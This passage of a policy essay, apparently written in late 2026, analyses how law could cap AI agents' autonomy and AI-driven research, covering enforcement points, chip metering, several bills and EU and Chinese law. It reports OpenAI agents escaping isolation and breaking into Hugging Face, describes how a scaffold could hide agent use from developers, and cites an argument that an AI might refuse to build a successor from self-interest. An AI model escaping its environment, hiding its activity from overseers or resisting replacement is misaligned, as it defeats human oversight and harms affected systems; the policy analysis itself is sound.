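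Campaigners who want to ban agents would object that 950 agents working for an hour without a human decision are nothing like an assistant. That is true, and a legislature could answer it only by choosing a much lower cap and giving up more of the benefit. Companies might object that the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's study, so a law requiring human approval would make agents less safe. This is a strong argument where accidental damage is concerned, and a sensible rule would require the automated check as well. But it does not justify removing the person. The agent's model and the reviewing model could share a weakness, and when 700 agents join the same attack, it is hard to be confident that a reviewing model would always refuse. People who fear losing control of AI also want humans to keep making the important decisions, and an automated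 reviewer would not satisfy them however accurate it was.

The combination would still miss an administrator who pastes a chatbot's commands without reading them, or a criminal who approves everything. It also would not have stopped the agents from escaping in July 2026, since OpenAI had already meant to isolate them. If OpenAI had counted all the agents as one project, a low enough cap on their combined work might have led someone to check what they were doing before the attack was over.

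## Who could enforce a limit on agentic use

Limits on permissions, approvals and total work all need somebody who can notice a breach and stop it. Suppose a factory's agent detects that a pump is wearing out and orders a new one. A developer runs the model on specialised chips, perhaps in a cloud host's computers. The factory has given the agent a purchasing account, the supplier's website takes the order, and a bank makes the payment. Somebody could enforce a limit at any of these points, but only the factory can follow the whole order, and it may be reluctant to stop the order because it wants the pump.

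| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every prompt and output, and the account behind it | The next call to the model | What the customer's software does with an output |
| Cloud host | Who rents its machines and how heavily they use them | The rented machines | The purpose of the work |
| Business deploying the agent | Tools, accounts, approvals and logs | Any action that goes through its own systems | Agents that staff run without telling it |
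| Website or bank | Requests to its own service | A login, an order or a payment | Anything the agent does elsewhere |
| Regulator with controls on the chip | How much computing takes place, and how fast | All computing beyond an allowance | Whether the computing serves a chatbot or an agent |

### Developers and cloud hosts

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can write a limit into its terms of use and refuse further calls from a customer who breaks it, which stops the agent. The developer can recognise an agent fairly easily if the customer uses the developer's format for tools, because each request then lists the tools and includes the results they have returned.

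A customer who wants to hide an agent can leave that list out. The scaffold can ask for the next command in ordinary words, run whatever comes back, and send the output as if a person had pasted it. The developer would see only a conversation about commands. Timing would reveal some of these agents, since no administrator pastes back results within a second three thousand times overnight, unless a programmer made the scaffold wait. If the scaffold switched between rival companies' models, as mini-swe-agent can, each developer would see only part of the run. No developer could then enforce a cap on total work unless the companies shared records.

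Terms of use also don't bind the company that wrote them. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

ControlAI's regulator brief proposes a "compute licence" for any cloud provider or data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100 H100 chips. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. ControlAI intends the licence to prevent unregulated AI development, and it would reveal less about agents. If the factory buys access to a model over the internet, its cloud host may be running only the scaffold, a small program that looks like any other business software. If the factory rents chips and runs an open-weight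 model on them, the host can see heavy use but can't easily tell one team of agents from a thousand short chats.

Neither the developer nor a cloud host can enforce a limit on a company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more computing than their proposed agreement would permit. They expected many of these to have open weights, and concluded that nobody could feasibly prevent people from using them.

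The hardware doesn't have to be very large. Suppose an open model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and an agent generates 50 tokens per second, so that each agent needs 10¹³ operations per second. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. If the software achieves a tenth of that speed, the chips can run

0.1 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹³ = 160 agents at once.

This rough figure suggests that a well-funded criminal group could run a sizeable team of agents without any developer or host knowing.

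### Licences and certificates for businesses

The business that deploys an agent is in the best position to limit it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advised companies to list their agents, with each agent's credentials and the networks it can reach, and to give each agent only the access it needs. But a business also gains the most from letting its agents work unattended, so two of the proposed instruments would have an outsider check the business.

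The first is ControlAI's application licence. Anyone who wanted to build an application on a licensed model would need one, and approval would be automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades". The brief doesn't mention scaffolds, and whether adding one counts as an upgrade depends on the baseline. Almost any agent scaffold is a large upgrade over the same model in a chat window, but most add nothing to the best results that evaluators obtained before the model got its licence. Scores in Starace's tests varied widely between scaffolds, so the choice of baseline could decide whether many applications are approved automatically. The evaluators' best results seem the more workable baseline, because a regulator could test each model once in the strongest scaffold available and then examine only the applications that went beyond it.

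However, neither baseline measures autonomy. Suppose the factory's licensed agent asks a person before placing each order, and the factory then removes that step. The agent is no more capable than before, so its licence would still be approved automatically, even though the agent now spends money without asking anyone. To limit autonomy, the licence would also have to depend on what the agent can reach and who approves its actions. Without these conditions, the licence would still be of some use, because the regulator would have a list of applications and ControlAI's proposed safety board could order any of them to shut down.

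Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy, come closer to measuring the right thing. Each certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues compare this to web security, where the company Cloudflare issues certificates to websites that meet basic requirements.

Autonomy certificates would be harder to check than website certificates. A browser can check a website's certificate on every visit, because the server only has to prove that it holds a certain secret key. An autonomy certificate describes how a program behaves, and a bank that receives a payment request can't tell whether the agent behind it still asks a person first. Changing the agent's tools would invalidate the certificate, but somebody would have to notice the change. Certificates would therefore work best when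 the certified company runs the agent on its own servers and customers can't alter it. They would also have little effect unless somebody refused to deal with uncertified agents.

### Websites, banks and agent identifiers

Websites and banks could enforce a limit on agentic use. An agent that buys, publishes or files something usually has to use another organisation's system, and that organisation can require a person to take part. Banks in the European Union already have to ask for two proofs of identity for most online payments, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. This can stop an unattended agent from paying, whatever model it uses and whoever owns the hardware, unless the customer has also given it access to the phone.

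A website can treat agents differently only if it can recognise them, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser looks much like a person. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent can shop for its users, and accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser.

Agent identifiers would allow a provider to identify its agents to websites. In a typical design, the provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a registry. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the registry. The website can then find out which company is responsible for the agent, whom the agent is acting for and what that person has authorised. If the agent misbehaves, the registry's operator can cancel the key, and every participating website can block the agent.

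Identifiers would be little help against a break-in. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its systems, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own. With an identifier, Hugging Face might have known sooner whom to call, but agents exploiting security flaws don't have to present one.

### Senator Warner's bill

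On the day of OpenAI's report, Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which would create such a registry. The bill would give people the right to choose an agent to act for them on large online platforms "on the same terms as a user", and the platforms would have to admit registered agents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would keep the registry and could remove providers that broke the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and for limiting and revoking a user's consent.

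The bill would also impose duties on agents, and in effect on their providers, similar to those a trustee owes a client. Users could not waive these duties, which would require an agent to follow its user's instructions, avoid self-dealing, protect the user's data and keep records that others could audit in real time. For example, a shopping agent could not steer its user towards a worse product because the seller had paid the provider a commission.

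The rule concerns loyalty more than autonomy. An agent could shop for a month without asking its user anything and still comply, as long as it did what the user wanted. The bill would even extend agents' reach by requiring platforms that now block them to let them in, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes might give attackers more ways in. A legislature that wanted to limit autonomy could still use the same registry, for instance by registering only agents that ask a person before spending more than a set amount.

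The bill assumes that agents will enter through a separate interface, and does not cover an agent that operates the user's own browser. It also doesn't settle who pays when an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" chooses one that costs far more than the user expected. Tech Policy Press argued that some prerequisites for the June draft did not exist yet, since agents would have to understand a consumer's particular interests and consumers would have to understand what their agents were doing. Because the bill concerns consumers' agents, it would probably not apply to the factory's purchasing agent or to agents that write software for a company. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the Hugging Face case. It would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive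 AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

### Controls inside the chip

A regulator could also limit the hardware. *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes "metered inference", in which a chip performs a set amount of computing, then stops until it receives new permission. The permission could be a signed message that only the regulator can produce. It might cover a period of time, a number of operations or possibly a number of tokens. If each permission lasted an hour, the regulator could stop a model within the hour by withholding the next one. Phones use similar technology to reject unapproved operating systems and to become useless if stolen. Similar controls could limit how fast a model runs or which other chips a chip can connect to.

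Metering would affect an open-weight model on private hardware if the chips had the feature, but it would be a poor way to limit agents. To protect privacy, Aguirre suggests that the oversight could be confined to measurements of computing, with no access to data or models. A thousand students using a chatbot and a team of agents working overnight might produce the same measurements. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations per second is also far too high to restrain ordinary agents. If each agent needs 10¹³ operations per second and the software again achieves a tenth of the chips' full speed, a system just below the cap could run a million of them. A regulator could give larger allowances to customers who accepted inspections, but enforcement would then depend mostly on the inspections.

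Aguirre disagrees somewhat with Scher and colleagues about how soon such controls could be ready. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a competent government trying to cheat in secret, with less secure options available in months. They would therefore rely on inspectors at first. Both views could be right, since a control good enough for a company that mostly obeys the law may not stop a hostile state from cheating.

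A sensible arrangement for the factory would have the developer count the agent's tokens, the factory restrict its purchasing account, and the bank have a person confirm each large payment. If the factory switched to an open-weight model on its own chips, nobody outside the factory would count tokens, but the bank would still ask for confirmation.

### Regimes that limit training or capability

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor chips closely but mostly leave the use of existing models alone. Countries would have to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use could help show whether anyone was doing forbidden training. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that people have legitimate reasons to run existing services such as ChatGPT. One of the checks they suggest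 relies on the much faster connections between chips that training needs compared with running a finished model. A data centre with slow connections could therefore not train large models, but it could run agents as freely as chatbots.

The agreement also does little about scaffolds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The agreement does limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, and it requires approval above 10²². Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a company could, without approval, use them for that week to train an old model to work better as an agent.

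Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors can verify much more easily whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could advance such research substantially. That judgement is now out of date, because agents can finish much longer tasks. The agreement's technical body could still restrict how fast chips run, and operators would have to power off chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

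The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, defines its target by capability, as the UK bill does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both describe the target as AI that exceeds human cognition, but the sponsors' own summary also includes AI that matches it. This difference could determine whether current models are lawful. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors first announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably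 don't intend the broadest reading.

Sanders and Casar also include any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, and there is a good case that adding a scaffold counts as modifying it. The definition applies to an "artificial intelligence system", which can include the software around a model. The phrase is probably meant to stop developers from selling a dangerous system with one part missing, and a scaffold could be that part.

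A defendant would answer that modifying a system means changing the system itself, for example by retraining its weights, and that connecting it to other software is only using it. American courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and breaking this one would carry up to 20 years in prison. Counting such connections as modification fits the bill's purpose better, but Congress shouldn't leave the question to a criminal trial. It could define a system's capabilities as what the system can do in the strongest publicly available scaffold on the day regulators assess it.

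The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A coding agent that can edit its own scaffold arguably already has the last of these. Neither the summary nor the news reports mention a limit on how long a lawful system may run or a requirement that people approve its actions. But advanced systems would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before public deployment, and the department might approve a model for chat but not for use as an agent.

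An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, includes "long-term autonomous operation" in its definition of superintelligence, along with superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Autonomy would help identify a superintelligence, but the definition would not limit the autonomy of weaker systems.

The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, Fortune reports, and some opponents object to the ban itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" when the sponsors announced it (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible while many of the most dire risks remain speculative. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development. He also argued that China would not stop because the United States did,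 so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

The argument about China is a serious objection to a ban in one country. The bill answers it only in part, by directing the government to seek international agreements while a domestic pause is already in force. The objection that the risks are speculative is weaker than it was before July because the Hugging Face break-in was a real incident, although it was far smaller than the catastrophes the sponsors fear.

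Both of Castro's arguments are weaker against a limit on use alone. American developers could keep building stronger models while their customers' agents worked under supervision, and Congress could lift the limit quickly if China gained a lead. Businesses would still lose some productivity and might switch to foreign open-weight models to avoid the limit.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains a general duty of human oversight that does not apply yet. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and its high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them.

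These duties were set to start in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, which are mostly parts of regulated products. The European Parliament adopted the change in June. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

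Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a business that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider. A company that put a general model in a scaffold to screen job applicants would therefore have to meet the oversight requirements itself once they apply.

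Even then, oversight will not usually mean approving each action. Article 14 would not prevent a recruitment agent from rejecting applicants all night if a competent person could follow its work and override or stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The agent that repairs a login fault is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably would not apply to it.

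Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. The restriction has exceptions, including explicit consent, and does not cover an agent that edits code or orders a pump.

China's main rules for language models, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company uses only internally. The measures make providers responsible for the content their services generate, and some providers must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures can cover an agent sold to the public, but they don't limit how long it runs or require a person to approve its actions. Other binding Chinese rules don't appear to limit what an agent may do alone either.

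No US federal statute limits the autonomy of AI agents, and the bills from Warner and from Sanders and Casar are still proposals. Ordinary laws, including those against breaking into computers, apply to what agents do. California is relying on existing law in its suit against OpenAI.

No jurisdiction appears to cap autonomy itself, whether by limiting running time, the number of actions taken without approval or the number of agents. In the United States, the European Union and China, a company can generally leave a coding agent running unattended for a month, as long as what the agent does is legal.

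## Limits on agents that do AI research

An agent left to work unattended for a month could spend that time building its own successor. This use of agents matters most to people who fear an *intelligence explosion*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to the early computer scientist I. J. Good. In 1964 Good predicted that the first machine smarter than humans would cause such an explosion, and that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

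Suppose a developer asks an agent to improve the training code so that the next model learns more from the same amount of computing. The agent changes how the code adjusts the weights, trains 40 small models with different settings, compares them and tries variations on the best. If the change works, engineers use it to train the next model, which then runs the experiments for the one after that. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It can continue even if the developer never releases any of the models.

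According to CSET, some observers now see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see people using ordinary tools in work they still direct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says it is plausible that automated research will bring a phase of accelerating growth. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that the gains will come from better tools and better coordination of agents as well as from better models. A ban on training new models would therefore stop only part of the loop, because agents could still write better scaffolds for existing ones.

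### ControlAI's rule and the meaning of "major"

ControlAI believes that without a rule against AI improving AI, its other prohibitions would not work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti argues that systems that can improve themselves or one another will easily break out of any limits a government places on AI.

The wording of this rule varies, as it does for the breakout rule. According to ControlAI's regulator brief, AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that humans did not write directly. Read literally, this would forbid a model from correcting even one typo in a training script. *A Narrow Path* is more lenient and forbids AI only "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", as starship006 quotes it. This would allow AI to write trivial functions and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to correct typos.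 A language model that trained itself by optimising its own parameters would break the rule.

Miotti's clearest case is that GPT-4 should not "considerably help" develop GPT-5. Miotti would allow AI to transcribe a developer's meetings and to design chips, even though better chips speed up all AI development. Most research falls between these examples. When the interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a model to write code to improve the company's systems, Miotti gave no firm answer, saying that such help lies on a spectrum and that courts could settle the edge cases.

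In October 2024, the blogger starship006 predicted that this boundary would be "either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful". For example, a short function that searches for good training settings seems trivial to starship006, yet its whole purpose is to make a model better. Programmers also let Copilot draft functions that they could have written themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time a tool must save before its role becomes major. AI companies would have "extraordinary incentives" to push against the rule, since it restricts their main activity. Starship006 would replace it with less burdensome measures centred on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if a model tries to defeat them.

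The plan's authors replied that their detailed policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. Most ordinary software would be unaffected. Another reader asked whether this definition would still include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It would, and Miotti uses ChatGPT as an example of a found system. The reply clarifies which systems the rule covers, but it doesn't answer starship006's question about how much help counts as major.

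The critique has become stronger since 2024. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. If writing code counts as a major role, the rule would require every leading developer to reorganise its engineering. If it counts as minor when people choose the experiments, the rule would permit most of what these companies do.

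A regulator could draw a clearer line by restricting who may start a training run. Agents could draft training code, but a named researcher would have to approve each run above a certain size. The software that assigns jobs to a company's chips normally records which account started each one, so an inspector could check those records. The rule would still miss a researcher who launched whatever the agent suggested without reviewing it.

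### Khanna's planned bill and two narrower ideas

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a federal ban on recursive self-improvement. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act that Khanna gave to CNBC in September. The bill would also prohibit models that can rewrite their main goals, or the controls that confine them and switch them off, without a person's involvement. Developers could resume such work only once the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved it. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

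How much these limits cover depends on how the final text defines a model that improves itself. In the example above, engineers and agents together produce a different model, a division of labour similar to the one Eric Drexler described for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. No model rewrites its own weights, so a company could say that none of its models was self-improving, and the agency would then have to rely on its power to license training.

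Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reports that he still wants a global pause on recursive self-improvement as part of a treaty with China, but does not expect a comprehensive treaty soon under President Trump.

A bill in California would set a more measurable limit. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium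 on self-improving AI. A share of computing is easier to audit than a "major role", although somebody would still have to decide which jobs count. If a laboratory doubles its chips, however, a 10% limit allows twice as much computing for self-improvement as before.

### Research that customers never see

A law that required a person to approve each step of any agent a company offers to the public would not cover internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company. A developer could keep a new model unreleased and run 10,000 copies of it as researchers without breaking that law. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar gap in one provision, which requires advanced systems to get approval before *public* deployment.

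*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes several dangers of letting agents do AI research inside a company. The agents might have goals their developer did not intend, or a rogue employee might misuse them. Dangerous abilities could also improve too quickly for governments to notice new threats, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to prepare defences. A rule on release could add to the problem, because while a regulator keeps a model from the public, only its developer can use it for research.

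A law can cover research that a company does internally. ControlAI's UK draft would make automating AI research an offence whether or not anyone released the result. Enforcing such a law would require someone to see the work, and a cloud host can see little more than that its chips are in use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check whether researchers really choose the experiments or just approve a list.

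### How much faster agents make research

The case for limiting research agents depends partly on how much faster they are than assistants. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If agents make 60% of research work three times faster, research overall goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.67 times faster. If assistants make the same 60% only 1.3 times faster, research overall goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.46) = 1.16 times faster. A project that would take unaided researchers 12 months would then take 7.2 months with agents and 10.3 with assistants, so limiting researchers to assistants would delay it by about three months.

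The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the work.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed with agents | Overall speed with assistants | Delay to the project from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.6 months |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.16 | 3.1 months |
| 90% | 2.50 | 1.26 | 4.7 months |

The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster AI research as a whole can go. If 40% of the work stays at human speed, even infinitely fast agents could make the whole only 2.5 times faster. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over that 40% as well. A rule that reserved certain decisions for people, such as which large training runs to start, would therefore limit the acceleration however good the agents became, as long as people took a significant amount of time to decide.

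None of these inputs is a measurement. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of research AI speeds up, and the share of code it writes is a poor proxy for it. A model could write nearly all the code for an experiment while people spent most of the project deciding what to test and what the results meant. Agents and assistants might also help with different parts of the work, because an agent can start the next experiment while the researchers are asleep.

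Evidence on the speed-up itself is limited. METR's pilot experiment implies a gain of about 1.8 times from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 on one task, but it did not compare either model with working without AI. In a 2025 METR trial that did make that comparison, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates. The short internal time horizons that Naam collected from OpenAI and Google are another reason for caution, because agents that need frequent checking have less of an advantage over assistants.

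Together, these results suggest that AI now saves a good deal of time on some research tasks, but they don't establish how much time it saves a whole laboratory. A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could help by having the government track self-improvement without banning it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

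### When chips are the bottleneck

Experiments need chips as well as researchers. Suppose that half of the 60% in the example is time spent waiting for training runs to finish. An agent cannot make a chip run faster, so only 30% of the work speeds up, and the table's first row applies. The limit would then delay the project by 1.6 months, and the feedback loop it was meant to slow would also be weaker. Agents need chips too, so a company with a fixed number of them might have to cancel experiments to run more agents.

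Agents could also make better use of scarce chips by dropping bad experiments early or by finding training methods that need less computing. Such methods matter especially under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which caps the computing in a training run, because they let developers train a stronger model within the same cap. If unaided researchers doubled training efficiency every 12 months, after three years a given amount of computing would achieve what once took 8 times as much. The figure would be about 11 times if assistants shortened the doubling time to 10.3 months, and 32 times if agents shortened it to 7.2 months. A government enforcing such a cap would therefore have good reason to restrict research agents too, as long as the small experiments behind these methods didn't run short of chips.

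Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research directly. A limit on agents would then mostly slow down people who violated that restriction, if the limit applied to them at all.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei has argued since September for slowing the improvement of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites as one reason that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. The second essay, from 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

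For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company calls this self-imposed limit an experiment. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

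The two-week wait limits when Anthropic may use a new model for capabilities research, but not how autonomously the model may work. During the wait, researchers could not even ask the model for advice on this work. Afterwards, the commitment would allow any number of agents to do it unattended.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the company loses by waiting to use a new model. Suppose its previous model already makes research 1.5 times faster and the new one would make it 1.67 times faster. During a 14-day wait, the company uses the old model to do research that would take 21 days unaided. The same research would have taken 12.6 days with the new model, so the company loses 1.4 days per model. With a 90-day wait, it would lose nine days. It would lose much more if the new model could do research that the old one could not do at all.

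Häggström says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) is Lifland's response for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

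Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considers this substantial and observes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He hopes that competitors will copy responsible practices, in what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run the Race to the Top, and so encourages others to do both. The delay would matter more if other companies adopted it, or if a legislature required one long enough to affect their plans.

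### Whether a limit would slow the loop for long

Supporters of an autonomy limit can point to the number of agents as well as their speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If a company had 3,000 researchers and each could properly supervise five agents, a rule requiring that supervision would limit the company to 15,000 agents. The researchers would also have a chance to notice if the agents' work went wrong. The number of agents is the best argument for the limit, because it applies even if agents are only modestly faster than assistants.

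Keeping people involved in AI research does not have to slow it down, so campaigners who want a slowdown may not get one this way. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers train AI specifically to do research with people. They expect this to speed up research and make the result safer.

Better models could also offset the limit. Suppose each new model made assisted work another 1.8 times faster, as in METR's pilot. After two new models, the factor for assistant use would rise from 1.3 to 4.2, and research as a whole would go 1.84 times faster, more than the agents in the original example achieved. Gains that large may not continue, since people still need time to read and decide, but the objection is serious for a limit on its own. It is much weaker if the limit accompanies an effective ban on stronger models, because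 then only better scaffolds and working habits could improve assistant use.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) questions whether the self-improvement loop will start as many people expect. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as humans do, and might decline to build one. This could matter for future systems with strong goals of their own. But today's agents do AI research when their developers tell them to, so Salib's argument gives little reason to leave developers unrestricted.

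Evasion is the harder problem. A developer under pressure could let researchers approve experiments in bulk, describe capabilities research as safety research, or move the work to a country without the rule. Lifland's group believes America's lead over China is too short for a long domestic slowdown, so it favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. An autonomy limit in one country could still slow its companies for months, especially if embedded evaluators could see who started each training run. But it would not restrain foreign competitors, and a company that expected to lose its lead would have a strong reason to cheat.
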